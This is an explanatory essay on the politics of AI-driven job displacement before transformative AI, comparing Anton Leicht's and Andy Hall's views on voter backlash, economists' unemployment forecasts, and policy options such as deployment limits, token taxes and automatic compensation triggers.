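# Labor Displacement Politics in the Years Before Transformative AI

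## How job loss could change the politics around AI

People may lose their jobs to AI, or believe they have, some years before AI changes the world on the scale that many AI safety plans prepare for. Workers vote, and some belong to unions, so changes in employment can affect regulation, taxes and public trust in AI companies. Safety plans depend on all three. For instance, a plan may require a government that will cooperate with developers, or a developer with enough money to delay a product for testing.

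AI on that larger scale is usually called *transformative AI*. In *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2016), written for the grantmaker then called the Open Philanthropy Project, Holden Karnofsky defined it roughly as AI that brings about a transition at least comparable to the agricultural or industrial revolution. He added a more detailed test, which AI could meet in several ways. One is to perform, unaided and at about the cost of human labor, the tasks behind most of the world's full-time jobs, or behind more than half of its wages, as they stood in 2016. Another is to do all the work of human scientists in developing some technology that then drives a transition of that size. AI that could do a tenth of the world's paid work would fall far short of this test, even though that work amounts to a great many jobs.

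Nobody knows when transformative AI will arrive, which makes it hard to plan for. In *AI Strategy Nearcasting*, Karnofsky proposed answering the strategic questions on the assumption that it arrives in a world "otherwise relatively similar to today's". A plan or analysis that makes this assumption is a *nearcast*. The term echoes "nowcasting", in which analysts estimate who would win an election held today, which is easier than predicting the real result. Nearcasting gives planners something concrete to work on. The assumption is most realistic if transformative AI comes soon, when they would have the least time to prepare. Karnofsky offered it as a starting point and expected reality to differ. In his own scenario, AI gains many new commercial uses, and perhaps has a substantial economic impact, before the transformation, but the world otherwise changes little.

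That combination is open to question, because a substantial economic impact usually changes politics too. *The first type of transformative AI?* (2025), by Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI, sketches several paths to artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do any intellectual task a person can. In a "silent intelligence explosion", AI has modest effects until a breakthrough leads to very rapid improvement, so AGI arrives in a world much like today's. In a "turbocharged economy", AI agents first spread through industry, growth speeds up and large numbers of people lose their jobs. By the time anyone can build AGI, AI is a far bigger political issue than it is now, and quite different groups may hold power. A nearcast suits the silent path but fits the turbocharged economy badly. Forethought does not think planning for the silent path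 is clearly wrong, but suspects that path gets too much attention because it is easier to picture.

### The chain from tasks to politics

Job loss would affect AI policy through a series of steps. AI takes over tasks, and employers cut staff or stop hiring. People blame AI. Voters and unions press politicians, and governments regulate, tax or restrict AI, which changes the conditions for AI developers and for safety work. The series can stop at any step. The later steps can also happen without AI displacing workers, since people may blame AI for job losses it did not cause.

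An imaginary accounting firm hires forty graduates each autumn to reconcile accounts, check invoices and write first drafts of audit papers. AI agents, programs that carry out multi-step tasks on their own, become able to do most of this work.

The graduates' work now has high *exposure*, which is the share of an occupation's tasks that AI could do or speed up. Exposure alone does not put anyone out of work. The economists Alex Imas and Soumitra Shukla point out that jobs are bundles of tasks, and that the more tasks a complex job contains, the harder it is to automate all of it. *The Politics of Jobless Prosperity*, a May 2026 essay, takes up this argument. If the agents check the invoices and the graduates spend the time with clients instead, the firm may need as many graduates as before. A firm may also choose not to automate some work. The Irish Times' *PwC UK applications jump 35% in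 graduate jobs drought* (2026) reports that PwC UK, the British arm of a "Big Four" accounting firm, kept some junior work unautomated so that staff could develop judgment.

*Displacement* is the loss of jobs, or of openings for new workers, because AI does the work. The accounting firm dismisses no one, but it hires ten graduates the next autumn and none the year after. Anton Leicht, a fellow at the Carnegie Endowment who writes on the politics of AI, described the incentive in a 2026 interview with the podcast ChinaTalk. Junior staff add little at first, and firms hire them largely as an investment in the experienced staff they will become. Skipping a hiring round is easier than firing people who already know the business, and each firm can hope that another will do the training. He said the American tax code adds to the incentive because it favors spending on AI over hiring people.

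The partners may still decide against it. They may worry about having nobody with five years' experience when they need someone to supervise the agents, or cheaper audits may bring in enough new clients to keep the graduates busy. However, Fortune (2025) reported on internal documents showing that PwC's American arm planned to cut entry-level hiring in the United States by almost a third over three years. The following summer, its chief executive, Paul Griggs, said the firm was hiring fewer junior consultants and accountants but more data scientists (Stan, 2026, *PwC is hiring fewer consultants as AI reshapes the job*). So a firm can cut some graduate jobs while adding others, though perhaps for different graduates.

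Forecasts for the whole economy vary widely. Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI developer Anthropic, believes that AI could displace half of all entry-level white-collar jobs within one to five years (Carnegie Endowment, 2026). *The Politics of Jobless Prosperity* reports that economists surveyed by the Forecasting Research Institute expected unemployment of around 5 percent, and only 6 percent in 2030 even if AI advanced rapidly.

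### Who gets the blame

An *AI-attributed layoff* is a job cut for which the employer names AI as a reason, whether or not AI was the cause. Counts of these layoffs depend on what employers announce, so they can overstate or understate displacement. Leicht told ChinaTalk that firms already blame AI for layoffs that have little to do with it, because AI makes a convenient story. Such a count would also miss the accounting firm, which has cut seventy openings over two autumns without laying anyone off. If the partners blame the hiring freeze on a slow economy, the graduates cannot easily tell whether that is true.

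It is just as hard for outsiders to tell whether AI is affecting hiring at PwC. When PwC UK took on fewer graduates in 2025, its head, Marco Amitrano, named weak productivity as the largest cause, according to Fortune. In October 2026 he flatly rejected the idea that AI would reduce the number of young people the firm hires, and blamed economic instability and low investment for the flat recruitment of the past year or two. Harris-Davison (2026), in *PwC chief*, reported these remarks and an intake of about 1,300, much the same as the year before. An employer that wants graduates to keep applying has a reason to play down AI's effect, but one would also expect a steady intake if he is right. A British graduate who listened to Amitrano would blame the economy for weak hiring that an American who read about Griggs might well blame on AI.

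Slow change can also lead workers to blame themselves. Sterri and Skjelbred (2025) argue in *Automation and its Discontents* that workers who lose out gradually, each on their own, may see this as a personal failure to keep their skills up to date rather than a shared misfortune.

### Pressure on politicians

If the graduates do blame AI, whether this matters in an election depends on *salience*, which is how much an issue influences people's votes. A voter can dislike AI intensely and still vote on the price of groceries. *Backlash* is organized demand for specific, punitive policies, which goes beyond salience, anxiety or a poor opinion of AI. *The Politics of Jobless Prosperity* found plenty of anxiety among Americans in the spring of 2026 but no backlash yet.

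Forty graduates are too few to swing an election, but lost job openings can also affect the votes of people whose own jobs are safe. The graduates have parents and friends, and voters judge the economy partly by how people like themselves are doing. Jordan Schneider, the host of ChinaTalk, said, "Everybody knows an accountant." He expects that rapid job losses in one industry or region would be enough to put AI and jobs on the front pages.

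The pressure may still fail to build. Battiston, Boffa and colleagues (2026) argue in *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue* that politicizing AI reduces its potential to mobilize people, which would be a problem for any party hoping to campaign on it. Unions may not apply much pressure either. Some would welcome barriers to AI, but Leicht observes in *AI & Jobs* that AI is less likely to affect union members' jobs. If he is right, the workers most threatened by office automation do not have the strongest organizations representing them.

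### What governments could do

Politicians who want to respond have several kinds of measure to choose from, and each would reach the accounting firm differently.

| Measure | Meaning | At the accounting firm |
|---|---|---|
| Compensation | Policy that pays or supports people who lose work, such as unemployment insurance or a basic income | Graduates without work receive money; the firm goes on automating |
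| Deployment limits | Rules on where and how employers may use AI | A human accountant must carry out certain audit work |
| Development limits | Rules on training more capable AI systems, or on the computing power used for it | The firm keeps the agents it has; better ones come later or never |
| Token tax | A tax on the units of text or data that an AI model processes and its seller bills for | Each automated audit costs more, so a graduate looks cheaper by comparison |
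| Automatic trigger | A clause that starts or enlarges a measure when an indicator, such as the unemployment rate, passes a set level | Support for first jobs begins once youth unemployment reaches the figure in the law |

For AI safety, the important difference is between limits on deploying AI and limits on developing it. A deployment limit could protect every junior accountant's job without slowing the training of new models. Sterri and Skjelbred suspect that a ban on deployment alone would be dangerous, because investors could keep funding research while they waited for the ban to end, and much more capable systems would then enter the economy all at once. Development limits affect safety directly, and their best-known advocates want them for reasons other than jobs. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), for example, proposes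 that states postpone AI substantially smarter than humans, potentially for decades, because of the risk of human extinction. Anger over hiring at accounting firms might add votes for development limits, or it might lead only to a deployment limit, such as a rule about audits.

Political pressure can also lead to poor laws, or to none. Leicht thinks political support is building for a platform that does not yet exist. A majority of Americans opposed a universal basic income in 2020, and he thinks barriers to AI adoption would hold an economy back while its competitors automated. Without workable proposals, politicians may lose interest or turn to familiar measures, such as the limits on automation in American ports. Familiar measures can also fail to help some of the people affected. Unemployment insurance in the United States generally depends on past wages, so it would do little for graduates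 who were never hired.

### What would change for developers and safety work

If governments act, the first effect on developers is lower revenue. Deployment limits shrink the market for AI agents, a token tax raises their price, and investors who were counting on office automation to pay for the next model may hold back. Politicians can also withdraw help. Leicht, in *AI Policy & Labor Politics*, lists permits, energy projects and support for investment among the favors they could cut, and thinks some politicians might do so before there are significant job losses.

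Leicht expects that once job loss becomes a political issue, lawmakers and journalists will ask how every AI safety proposal would affect jobs, and proposals without a good answer will get lower priority. A safety organization could join the workers and industries that AI threatens, hoping to slow development, but it would risk its standing with politicians who favor the technology. It could side with the developers, but it would then share in any backlash against them. If it stayed neutral, it might find no politician willing to spend effort on its behalf.

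All this assumes that the law applies to AI developers and passes in time. A rule that a human must sign each audit would bind accountants but change little for AI laboratories. If transformative AI comes within a year or two of the first hiring freeze, the legislature may not have passed a law by then.

### Four views

Leicht argues that jobs will become the main issue in AI politics and push the others aside. *The Politics of Jobless Prosperity* predicts real backlash only if unemployment rises by at least two percentage points and the public has a clear story that AI is to blame. Sterri and Skjelbred want to use public anger over job loss, which they believe could win a lasting international ban on frontier AI research. *AI Safety Should Prioritize the Future of Work* (2025) makes the milder argument that protecting human labor belongs within AI safety. In an objection that Leicht reports,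 the writer Zvi Mowshowitz leans toward leaving labor politics out of safety plans because he thinks the scale of AGI dwarfs these disputes.

The disagreement is partly about whether fear of job loss can sway voters before unemployment does, and whether politics can change at all before transformative AI arrives. It is also about what angry voters would target, because people who want AI out of their workplace may not care what happens in AI labs.

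## The view that jobs will become the main issue in AI politics

Anton Leicht developed this view in several essays in 2025 and has revised parts of it since. When he began, in February 2025, OpenAI had just released two early AI agents, Operator and Deep Research. He assumed that agents like these would soon displace some office workers, and he looked to history to predict what would follow. In Britain, the power loom led to riots and later to trade unions and the Labour Party. In the United States, factory automation in the 1910s and 1920s drew workers into the cities and helped make the New Deal possible.

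### Why jobs would crowd out other issues

He gives three reasons. First, voters notice job loss, because they know when they or their friends lose work and the news covers unemployment figures closely. The rest of the country can ignore a declining steel town, but AI would affect offices almost everywhere, so most people would know someone who had lost a job to it. Second, voters care about job loss, because how secure they feel at work affects both their vote and their view of the economy. Third, parties have campaigned on jobs for generations, so a politician who has never thought about AI can still demand job guarantees from employers or a ban on automating certain tasks.

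Other AI issues lack these advantages. In a later essay, Leicht called harms to privacy and intellectual property too abstract for most voters, and noted that they could recall no precedent for losing control of an AI system. He therefore expected reporters to ask about jobs before they asked about China or safety, and headlines about a new model to start with the jobs it threatened. His example was the White House launch of Stargate, a $500 billion plan by OpenAI, SoftBank and Oracle to build computing capacity. The executives promised great advances in science and productivity, but reporters repeatedly asked about unemployment.

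These reasons explain why governments fear unemployment from any cause. For jobs to become the main issue in AI politics, voters must also connect unemployment with AI, which is hard when employers give conflicting reasons for a hiring freeze.

Leicht thinks jobs could become the main issue in AI politics before mass unemployment arrives. In *AI & Jobs: Two Phases of Automation* (July 2025), he predicted that AI would at first resemble earlier automation. Agents would take over some tasks, workers would move to others, and lower prices would create new demand. Much deeper displacement would come perhaps five years later, once agents needed no human help and could do so many kinds of work that displaced workers had nowhere to go. By then, the parties would already have taken positions and formed alliances during the mild phase. People who had warned of mass displacement would also have lost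 credibility, because they would have seemed wrong for several years.

### How little job loss it might take

In his 2026 interview with ChinaTalk, Leicht said that unemployment might realistically rise by one percentage point during the transition, and that this would be politically unsustainable. An economist might accept the rise in exchange for a more productive economy, but he did not think voters would. His threshold is imprecise, because in the same answer he spoke of two or three years of unemployment at 8 or 9 percent, which is far more than one point above recent American levels.

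Leicht's argument depends less on how many people lose work than on who they are and who gains from publicizing it. Populists in both parties already tell a story about technology oligarchs, and any layoff that involves AI fits it. Leicht imagines a few companies failing and blaming AI, with 20,000 people losing their jobs. The news would report that AI wiped out those jobs, and it would hardly matter whether AI really caused the failures.

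The story of AI job losses would be more powerful if it involved entry-level office jobs. Leicht thinks the public has limited sympathy for a steelworker who loses his job at 55, but many parents hope their children will study hard and start a professional career. Governments also know roughly how to help the steelworker, through early retirement or wage insurance, but they have nothing similar for a 22-year-old who cannot start a career. Leicht and Ball (2026) add in *Betting on Humans* that many graduates borrowed heavily for college because they expected a professional salary, and may turn against a society that seems to have misled them.

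Leicht had been less sure of this sympathy a year earlier. In *AI & Jobs: Enter Populism?*, from August 2025, he noted that the most exposed workers are young and urban and tend to vote Democratic. Republicans could dismiss their losses as other people's problem, and some of the party's base might enjoy seeing coastal professionals lose their jobs. If that is right, a shortage of graduate jobs would divide the country along party lines instead of alarming parents everywhere. His interviewer, Jordan Schneider, raised the further difficulty that parts of Europe put up with very high unemployment for about a decade. Leicht replied that politics there had not been very stable either.

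### Support for a platform that does not exist

In June 2025, Leicht thought politicians were ready to act on AI and jobs but had nothing workable to propose. Barack Obama and Steve Bannon, the populist and former Trump strategist, had both predicted that it would soon be a major issue. Each party could hope to gain from it. Democrats could blame job losses on the Republicans' allies in Silicon Valley, and Republicans could add AI to the global and technological trends they promised to protect workers from.

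Leicht tested the available ideas by asking whether a mainstream politician would be happy to introduce them as a bill the next day, and none passed. A universal basic income was unpopular, and he thought it would also leave people dependent on the state. People whose labor nobody needs have little leverage if a government decides to stop paying them, because they can't threaten to strike. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had suggested giving everyone a share of computing power instead, but few voters want computing power. Leicht liked the idea of steering AI toward tools that assist workers, but developers had strong commercial reasons to build autonomous agents. He expected firms to find ways around barriers to adopting AI.

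He thought the political energy was too strong to fade for lack of good ideas. Politicians would adapt programs they already favored. For example, opponents of monopoly would try to separate AI developers from the largest technology companies, and supporters of tariffs would promise factory jobs that AI could not take. Lawmakers would consult AI developers and policy organizations at first, but would stop treating them as trusted advisers if their ideas proved unusable. After that, specialists would have influence only to the extent that they had political power of their own.

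A year later, he and Ball offered a platform. They would stop the tax system from favoring AI over workers, improve job training, and give government statisticians access to data on how businesses use AI, most of which only the developers hold. Their boldest proposal is a subsidy for junior jobs. In its simplest form, an employer could deduct part of a new worker's wage from its taxes for five years, starting at half and falling by ten percentage points each year. The scheme would expire after perhaps a decade. A higher corporate income tax would help pay for it.

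Leicht and Ball want the subsidy to keep firms looking for ways to use junior staff while nobody knows whether AI will make those workers unnecessary. They reject automation bans and job guarantees because these would freeze today's labor market in place. They admit that their own proposal also distorts the market and that employers might exploit it. They accept the risk partly because they expect that if moderate politicians offer only small improvements to programs voters already distrust, voters will prefer populists, who at least take the problem seriously.

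Bruenig (2026), in *AI could destroy the labor market*, doubts that the problem calls for new ideas, because he thinks governments already know how to deal with unemployment, whatever its cause. If he is right, adapting an old program may be sensible. He was responding to a survey by Blue Rose Research, a Democratic firm, in which 54 percent of Americans wanted the government to respond to AI unemployment by creating good jobs and 17 percent favored direct income support. The survey supports Leicht's doubts about a basic income but also suggests that a familiar jobs program could be popular.

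Politicians' proposals so far mostly fit his prediction, though they came later than the few months he expected. According to Brookings' *Getting to all-of-the-above* (2026), AI's effect on work was barely on the policy agenda until 2026, especially at the federal level. Public anxiety and the coming election then produced many proposals at once, which Brookings called "a soup, not a plan". One of them, from Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, would tax AI to fund a mass employment program, a remedy best known from the 1930s (Casar (2026), in *Tax AI to Create Jobs*).

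Specialists still have a role, however. The Urban Institute and the American Enterprise Institute, two established think tanks, have set up a commission on AI and the workforce led by Gina Raimondo, a Democrat and former commerce secretary, and Paul Ryan, a former Republican Speaker of the House. The commission plans to study the effects of AI for a year and then recommend policies. At the launch, Raimondo spoke of "a hunger for practical solutions", according to The Job's *Economic Stabilizers*.

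### The split on the American right

Leicht's February 2025 essay also predicted trouble for the coalition that had just taken power in Washington. The coalition combined Donald Trump's populist supporters with a "tech right" of executives and investors such as Elon Musk and David Sacks, who became the White House AI adviser. Both groups favored rapid AI development, but Leicht thought they could agree only while its harms stayed hidden. At the Stargate launch, Trump predicted that the project would create American jobs. Altman did not contradict him, although he was well known for expecting AI to disrupt employment so much that society would need a new social contract. Trump had won two elections on the economy, so job losses would threaten his main appeal to voters. But many in the tech right thought it indefensible to slow AI down, especially while China was competing.

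Leicht found a test case in an argument over H-1B visas, which let American employers hire skilled foreign workers. In December 2024 the populists demanded protection for American workers, even at some cost to growth and competitiveness. The tech right wanted firms to be able to hire the best people from any country, even if this angered conservative voters. The tech right more or less won, but Leicht did not expect the result to last, partly because of the fall of Vivek Ramaswamy, an entrepreneur and Trump ally. The case shows how each side weighs jobs against growth. It is weaker evidence about AI, because hostility to immigration was part of the dispute, and Leicht did not want to rely heavily on the analogy.

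The right did split over AI, but the largest fights have not been about jobs. In 2025 some Republicans proposed a ten-year ban on state AI regulation, and 99 senators voted to remove it. Leicht, in *Don't Build An AI Safety Movement*, credited the defeat to popular opposition, whose figureheads were Bannon and Senator Marsha Blackburn. American Affairs' *Beyond Safetyism* (2025) attributes it to social conservatives and defenders of states' rights. In May 2026 more than 60 "America First" leaders, including Bannon, made a demand about safety, asking the White House to require government vetting of the most powerful AI systems before release (Maginnis, *The MAGA Revolt Against AI Reveals a Deeper Battle Over Authority*, 2026). The American Conservative's *How AI Is Splitting the Right* lists the displacement of American workers among the skeptics' worries, alongside the power of a small elite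 and the effects on families and children.

By August 2025, Leicht no longer expected job losses to turn the Republican Party against AI. A governing party that invites technology executives to the White House and promotes data centers cannot easily campaign against AI, and it would lose donors if it tried. He expected Republicans to say that AI was replacing office jobs in Democratic cities with construction and factory jobs elsewhere. He thought Democrats would campaign against AI and big technology companies on behalf of workers.

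Some Democrats and their allies have done this. The office of Senator Bernie Sanders, an independent who sits with the Democrats, published *The Big Tech Oligarchs War Against Workers* (2025), and Casar's article opens with the prospect of unemployment as high as in the Great Depression. Republicans have stayed close to the industry. *Corporate mercenary is a bipartisan profession* (Legum and Crosby, 2026) reports that AI executives and companies gave $42 million to Trump's main political fund, MAGA Inc., in the 2026 election cycle. The parties differ less over who should share in the profits. According to Windfall Trust's *Brief #12*, Sanders has proposed a tax on AI companies' equity and Trump has explored voluntary government stakes in them.

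### Data centers and hacking came first

Jobs had not crowded out other AI issues by the end of 2026. The most visible fight was about data centers. *The Fight Against AI Data Centers Is Important* (Schneier and Sanders, 2026) described opposition to them as a primary theme in American politics that crossed party lines. In the November midterms, large majorities of voters opposed building them in their own communities (CBS News, *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections*, 2026).

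Opposition to data centers may still be partly about jobs. Brookings' *Data center backlash signals a fight over AI power* (2026) treats the local disputes as a proxy for wider anxiety about AI's effect on jobs and daily life. Leicht also told ChinaTalk that people project their worries about technology onto the buildings, but added that some simply dislike large construction projects nearby. A vote against a data center does not show which of these reasons motivated it.

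The other issue was cybersecurity. Anthropic's Mythos model was so good at hacking that alarmed banks contacted the Treasury, and an administration that had opposed regulating AI intervened. Leicht said the resulting executive order and the arrangements around it focus far too heavily on cyber risk because of that one episode. He concluded that chance events drive much of AI policy. In 2025 he had expected any agenda without a clear link to jobs, including security, to lose attention. He now thinks officials can act on safety without much public pressure, so jobs might dominate elections and still leave room for safety policy.

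### Wide but shallow concern

The main objection to Leicht's view is that many people worry about AI and jobs, but few vote on the issue. The midterms gave this objection some support. In PBS News' *AP Voter Poll* (2026), about four in ten voters called the economy the country's most important issue, and about three in ten chose the state of democracy. Most were concerned about gas and grocery prices. Democrats won, and CBS News (2026) attributed the Republicans' losses to economic issues, but that does not show that a message about AI helped. jasmi.news' *AI populism's warning shots* reported in the spring that AI was rising in salience faster than any other issue, though an issue can rise quickly and still rank low.

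Leicht had partly answered the objection before the vote. He told ChinaTalk that the midterms might be fairly quiet on AI because politicians did not yet know what voters wanted or what to propose. After studying the results, he said, both parties would conclude that they had to act before the next election, and serious legislation would follow in 2027. He had also argued in August 2025 that fear of losing a job usually matters more in politics than actual job losses, so his prediction does not depend on unemployment rising first. His reply explains why politicians kept quiet, but not why worried voters put other issues first.

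He is now more confident about the politics than about the economics. In *Betting on Humans*, he and Ball insist that nobody can know what AI will do to employment. Yet he told ChinaTalk that he saw "basically no way" for job disruption not to become a major issue once it happened somewhere. The next Congress will test his forecast of action in 2027. If it does nothing about jobs, he could still say that the disruption had not yet begun, because he has never said how much job loss without a political reaction would prove him wrong.

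## The view that no backlash comes until unemployment rises

Leicht expects fear of AI to change politics before many people lose their jobs, but Andy Hall, who wrote *The Politics of Jobless Prosperity*, expects the political change to come after the job losses. Hall is a professor of political economy and the founder of Free Systems, which Stanford Graduate School of Business' *A 'Radical' Lab Races to Study AI's Impact on Democracy* describes as a lab that publishes quickly online because AI moves faster than government. He thinks nobody knows whether mass unemployment will come, but claims that a real backlash will follow if it does, and that governments have perhaps a couple of years to prepare.

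### Anxiety without backlash

Anxiety about AI becomes a backlash when people go from telling pollsters they are worried to campaigning for measures such as requiring employers to get their workers' consent before automating. Hall expects a backlash to also bring demands for bans on AI in particular industries, much heavier taxes and action against the largest AI companies. He thinks that in American politics it is a long way from worry to such demands.

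In May 2026 Hall saw three signs that the backlash had hardly begun. First, voters did not rank AI among their 20 most important issues. When Fox News asked people that April to name their top issue in their own words, at most 1 percent named AI, since all the answers outside the main categories totaled 1 percent. Second, politicians were not proposing anything radical. Hall collected three years of state bills on AI and found that most dealt with near-term matters such as child safety and schools. The bills about work mainly limited how employers could use AI to monitor people or to decide whom to hire and fire. Third, the parties agreed only in general terms on regulating AI. Democrats wanted more intervention in the economy, while Republicans tended to propose bills on data collection and workforce planning.

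The last of these signs is the weakest, because one party could lead a backlash without the other. There was also an exception, since some politicians were already calling for a moratorium on data centers, which is a specific and punitive demand. Hall replied that data centers are only one part of AI and that some opponents simply dislike large buildings nearby, as Leicht also noted. November's votes make the exception harder to set aside. Saunders, in *AIPolitics 15*, agrees with Hall that no backlash over lost jobs had begun by May but argues that a political and cultural one had.

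### Two points of unemployment

Hall's threshold for a backlash is a rise in unemployment of at least two percentage points that the public clearly blames on AI. He bases the number on the historical link between unemployment and presidential elections. Recent estimates suggest that one extra point of unemployment lowers the vote share of the president's party by about one point, so a two-point rise before the 2028 election would lower the Republicans' share by about two points.

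Trump won the national vote in 2024 by about 1.5 points, with 49.8 percent to Kamala Harris's 48.3. If he had lost two points of his share, he would have finished half a point behind her, or 2.5 points behind if those voters had switched to Harris. Losing two points in every state would also have cost him Pennsylvania, Michigan and Wisconsin, and with them the presidency. This comparison only shows how much two points can matter, because the Democrats held the White House in 2024 and a rise in unemployment that year would have hurt Harris.

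*Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) puts the American population aged 16 and over at about 270 million, of whom 62 percent, or about 167 million, have a job or are looking for one. Two percentage points of unemployment is therefore about 3.3 million people, more than a hundred times Leicht's imagined wave of 20,000 layoffs.

Hall calls his two-point threshold "obviously arbitrary". The estimate behind it is linear, with a three-point rise in unemployment reducing the incumbent's vote share by three points, so it gives no reason to think a backlash begins at two. Two points is roughly enough to change the result of a close election, but voters can throw out a president over unemployment without demanding limits on AI.

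Much therefore depends on whether people blame AI, and they may not even agree that unemployment has risen. The political scientists Stephen Ansolabehere, Marc Meredith and Erik Snowberg asked Americans in 2006 about unemployment and the price of gas. They reported in Good Authority's *Sociotropic voting and the media* (2010) that people learned about gas prices from daily life but about unemployment from the media, and that their party loyalties influenced how they perceived unemployment. Republicans might therefore play down a rise in unemployment under a Republican president, whatever its cause.

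### When the economy grows but jobs disappear

Another reason Hall gives to distrust the estimate is that it comes from decades when unemployment usually rose while the economy shrank. If AI does what its developers predict, unemployment would rise while the economy boomed, which he calls "jobless prosperity."

He thinks voters would react differently to that. The Depression hurt bankers as well as farmers, and he believes this helped make the New Deal possible. In an AI boom, people without work would watch a small group become extremely rich, and would be furious at being shut out. The closest precedent he finds is the Industrial Revolution, when politics took most of a century to adjust. The "China shock", in which imports from China cost many American factory workers their jobs while the wider economy grew, was similar but smaller.

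Past elections cannot easily show whether growth would calm or anger voters. Christensen, Persson and Schwenk (2025), in *Processing macroeconomic signals*, concluded that historical data do not vary enough to separate the effects of growth and unemployment, so they ran experiments. They asked about 3,000 people in each of the United States, Germany and Sweden to judge imaginary economies. For a third of the participants, the researchers varied growth, unemployment, inflation and the stock market independently. An American might have to say whether she would vote for a president who had overseen 5 percent growth and a three-point rise in unemployment.

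All four indicators separately affected how people said they would vote. Growth might therefore soften the penalty for unemployment without removing it. Inflation had an especially strong effect on how people judged the economy, so a government might also gain if AI lowered prices. The other participants saw only one indicator and guessed the rest. They tended to assume that the indicators improved or worsened together, so when they read that unemployment had risen, they guessed that output and share prices had fallen. News of job losses might convince voters that a booming economy was in recession. However, participants did not learn who received the gains from growth in the imaginary economies, and Hall's prediction of fury depends on that.

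Jobless prosperity may also never arrive. Saunders cites the economist Alex Imas, who argues that as AI makes many goods and services cheaper, people will spend more on work they value because a human does it, such as care and mentoring. If those jobs grow fast enough, displaced workers can move into them. Some regions would suffer and the adjustment would be slow, but the country would not have a large class of people shut out of work.

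### How the effects could spread

The 3.3 million people in Hall's threshold could swing the vote by two points on their own only if most of them changed sides. Hall expects the effects to spread to others, citing Stigler's observation in *General economic conditions and national elections* (1973) that votes shift by far more than the number of people directly affected can explain.

Hall leaves out that Stigler doubted that economic conditions had much effect on elections at all. The economist Arthur Okun defended the link in *Comments on Stigler's Paper* (1973). Stigler had used the example of a three-point rise in unemployment. Okun pointed out that people move in and out of unemployment, so such a rise meant that an extra 12 percent of adult male workers had been out of work at some time in the past year. A later study, *Fluctuations in U.S. Voting Behavior*, tested for economic voting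 in the presidential elections from 1916 to 1984 and found strong support for it.

At Okun's ratio, a two-point rise in the unemployment rate would put an extra 8 percent of workers out of a job at some time during the year, or about 13 million people today. His figure described men in the early 1970s, and AI might produce a different pattern. If displaced workers stay unemployed for years because no similar jobs remain, the same unemployment rate will affect fewer people, but more severely.

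People who never lose work may still change their votes. In *Mecro-Economic Voting* (2014), Ansolabehere, Meredith and Snowberg proposed that voters judge the national economy by what happens to people like themselves. Survey respondents' estimates of the unemployment rate followed conditions among similar people and were correlated with how the respondents voted. When a state's unemployment rose, people there also viewed the national economy and the president less favorably.

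The political effects of displacement could also fail to spread if people judge the economy by how others like them are doing. An electrician whose friends all have plenty of work may think the economy is fine even when graduates in a distant city cannot find jobs.

The survey correlation is weaker evidence than it looks, because people may adjust their view of the economy to fit the party they already support. Research quoted in *Update on effects of economy on political attitudes and behavior* (2025) attributes most or all of the link between individuals' economic views and their votes to this adjustment. It is a less likely explanation for the link between state unemployment and support for the president, since voters' loyalties do not set the unemployment rate.

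### What economists expect

If Hall is right about the threshold, a backlash depends on whether AI pushes unemployment that high. Karger and colleagues surveyed 69 economists, along with AI experts, skilled forecasters and members of the public, between October 2025 and February 2026. They described three levels that AI might reach by 2030. With slow progress, AI can do half of the freelance programming jobs that take an experienced person a day. With moderate progress, it can do almost all of the programming jobs that take five days. With rapid progress, it surpasses people at most mental and physical tasks, and outperforms every freelance programmer, paralegal and clerical worker.

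On average, the economists put the probability of slow progress at 39 percent, moderate progress at 47 percent and rapid progress at 14 percent. Their median forecasts for the American economy were as follows.

| Forecast | Slow | Moderate | Rapid | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unemployment, 2030 | 5% | 5% | 6% | 5% |
| Unemployment, 2050 | 5% | 6% | 6% | 5% |
| Unemployment at ages 20–24, 2030 | 9% | 10% | 11% | 9.5% |
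| Yearly economic growth, 2025–2029 | 2.0% | 2.6% | 3.3% | 2.5% |

The economists' forecasts of unemployment in 2030 differ by one percentage point between slow and rapid AI progress, which is half of Hall's threshold. If unemployment rose from 4 to 6 percent, it would reach the threshold, but the economists expected half of that rise even with slow progress. Politicians could then argue over whether AI or something else caused the rise.

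AI has advanced since the economists answered, and they might now think rapid progress more likely. That alone would not change their forecasts much, because on these medians even an economist certain of rapid progress would expect only 6 percent unemployment. Karger and colleagues found that the economists disagreed mainly about what very capable AI would do to the economy, and much less about whether it would arrive. In their written answers, the economists stressed how slowly firms had adopted earlier technologies such as electricity. The AI experts were gloomier about the long run and forecast 8 percent unemployment in 2050 if progress is rapid.

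The researchers invited thousands of experts, but few took part. The economists who did were younger and more often European than those invited, so the researchers weighted the answers to correct for this. Medians also leave out extreme outcomes. The economists' pooled forecasts for rapid progress gave about a one-in-seven chance that fewer than 45 percent of adults would be working or looking for work by 2050.

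The economists did expect a mild form of jobless prosperity if AI progresses rapidly. Besides faster growth, they forecast that the richest tenth of households would own 75 percent of the country's wealth by 2030, up from 71 percent in 2023. Leicht fears that office workers will suffer most, but the economists expected a more familiar kind of job loss. Skilled trades and industrial jobs would shrink to 8 percent of the workforce by 2050, while business and analytical jobs would still make up about a fifth, much as they do now.

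### Measurement and automatic triggers

Hall doubts that AI companies can write a new social contract before the public has asked for one. He wants them to help measure job loss instead. Governments cannot yet say precisely how many jobs AI has eliminated, and he expects them to act on emotion if they don't know. He also wants researchers to work out good policies in advance, because governments in a crisis use whatever ideas are at hand. The survey suggests that economists may not like the popular ideas. Among the public, 57 percent supported a government job for anyone who wants one, compared with 14 percent of the economists. Most of the economists preferred retraining.

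His other proposal is an automatic trigger, under which AI companies would commit now to sharing profits and compensating displaced workers but would pay only if unemployment reached a set level. People who disagree about the future can still agree on a trigger, because a company that expects few job losses also expects to pay little, and a worker who fears mass layoffs gets a promise before they happen. Nobody has to adopt a radical policy because of a forecast that may prove wrong. Hall borrows the reasoning from the economic historian Douglass North and the political scientist Barry Weingast, who argued that institutions built in calm times can bind governments in turbulent ones. A later Congress could still repeal the law just as the payments came due.

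The economist interviewed in Platformer's *An economist's case against the AI jobs-pocalypse* sees less reason to wait for better data. She says the United States is already failing people who are out of work, and that only a lack of political will prevents known remedies, such as overhauling unemployment insurance.

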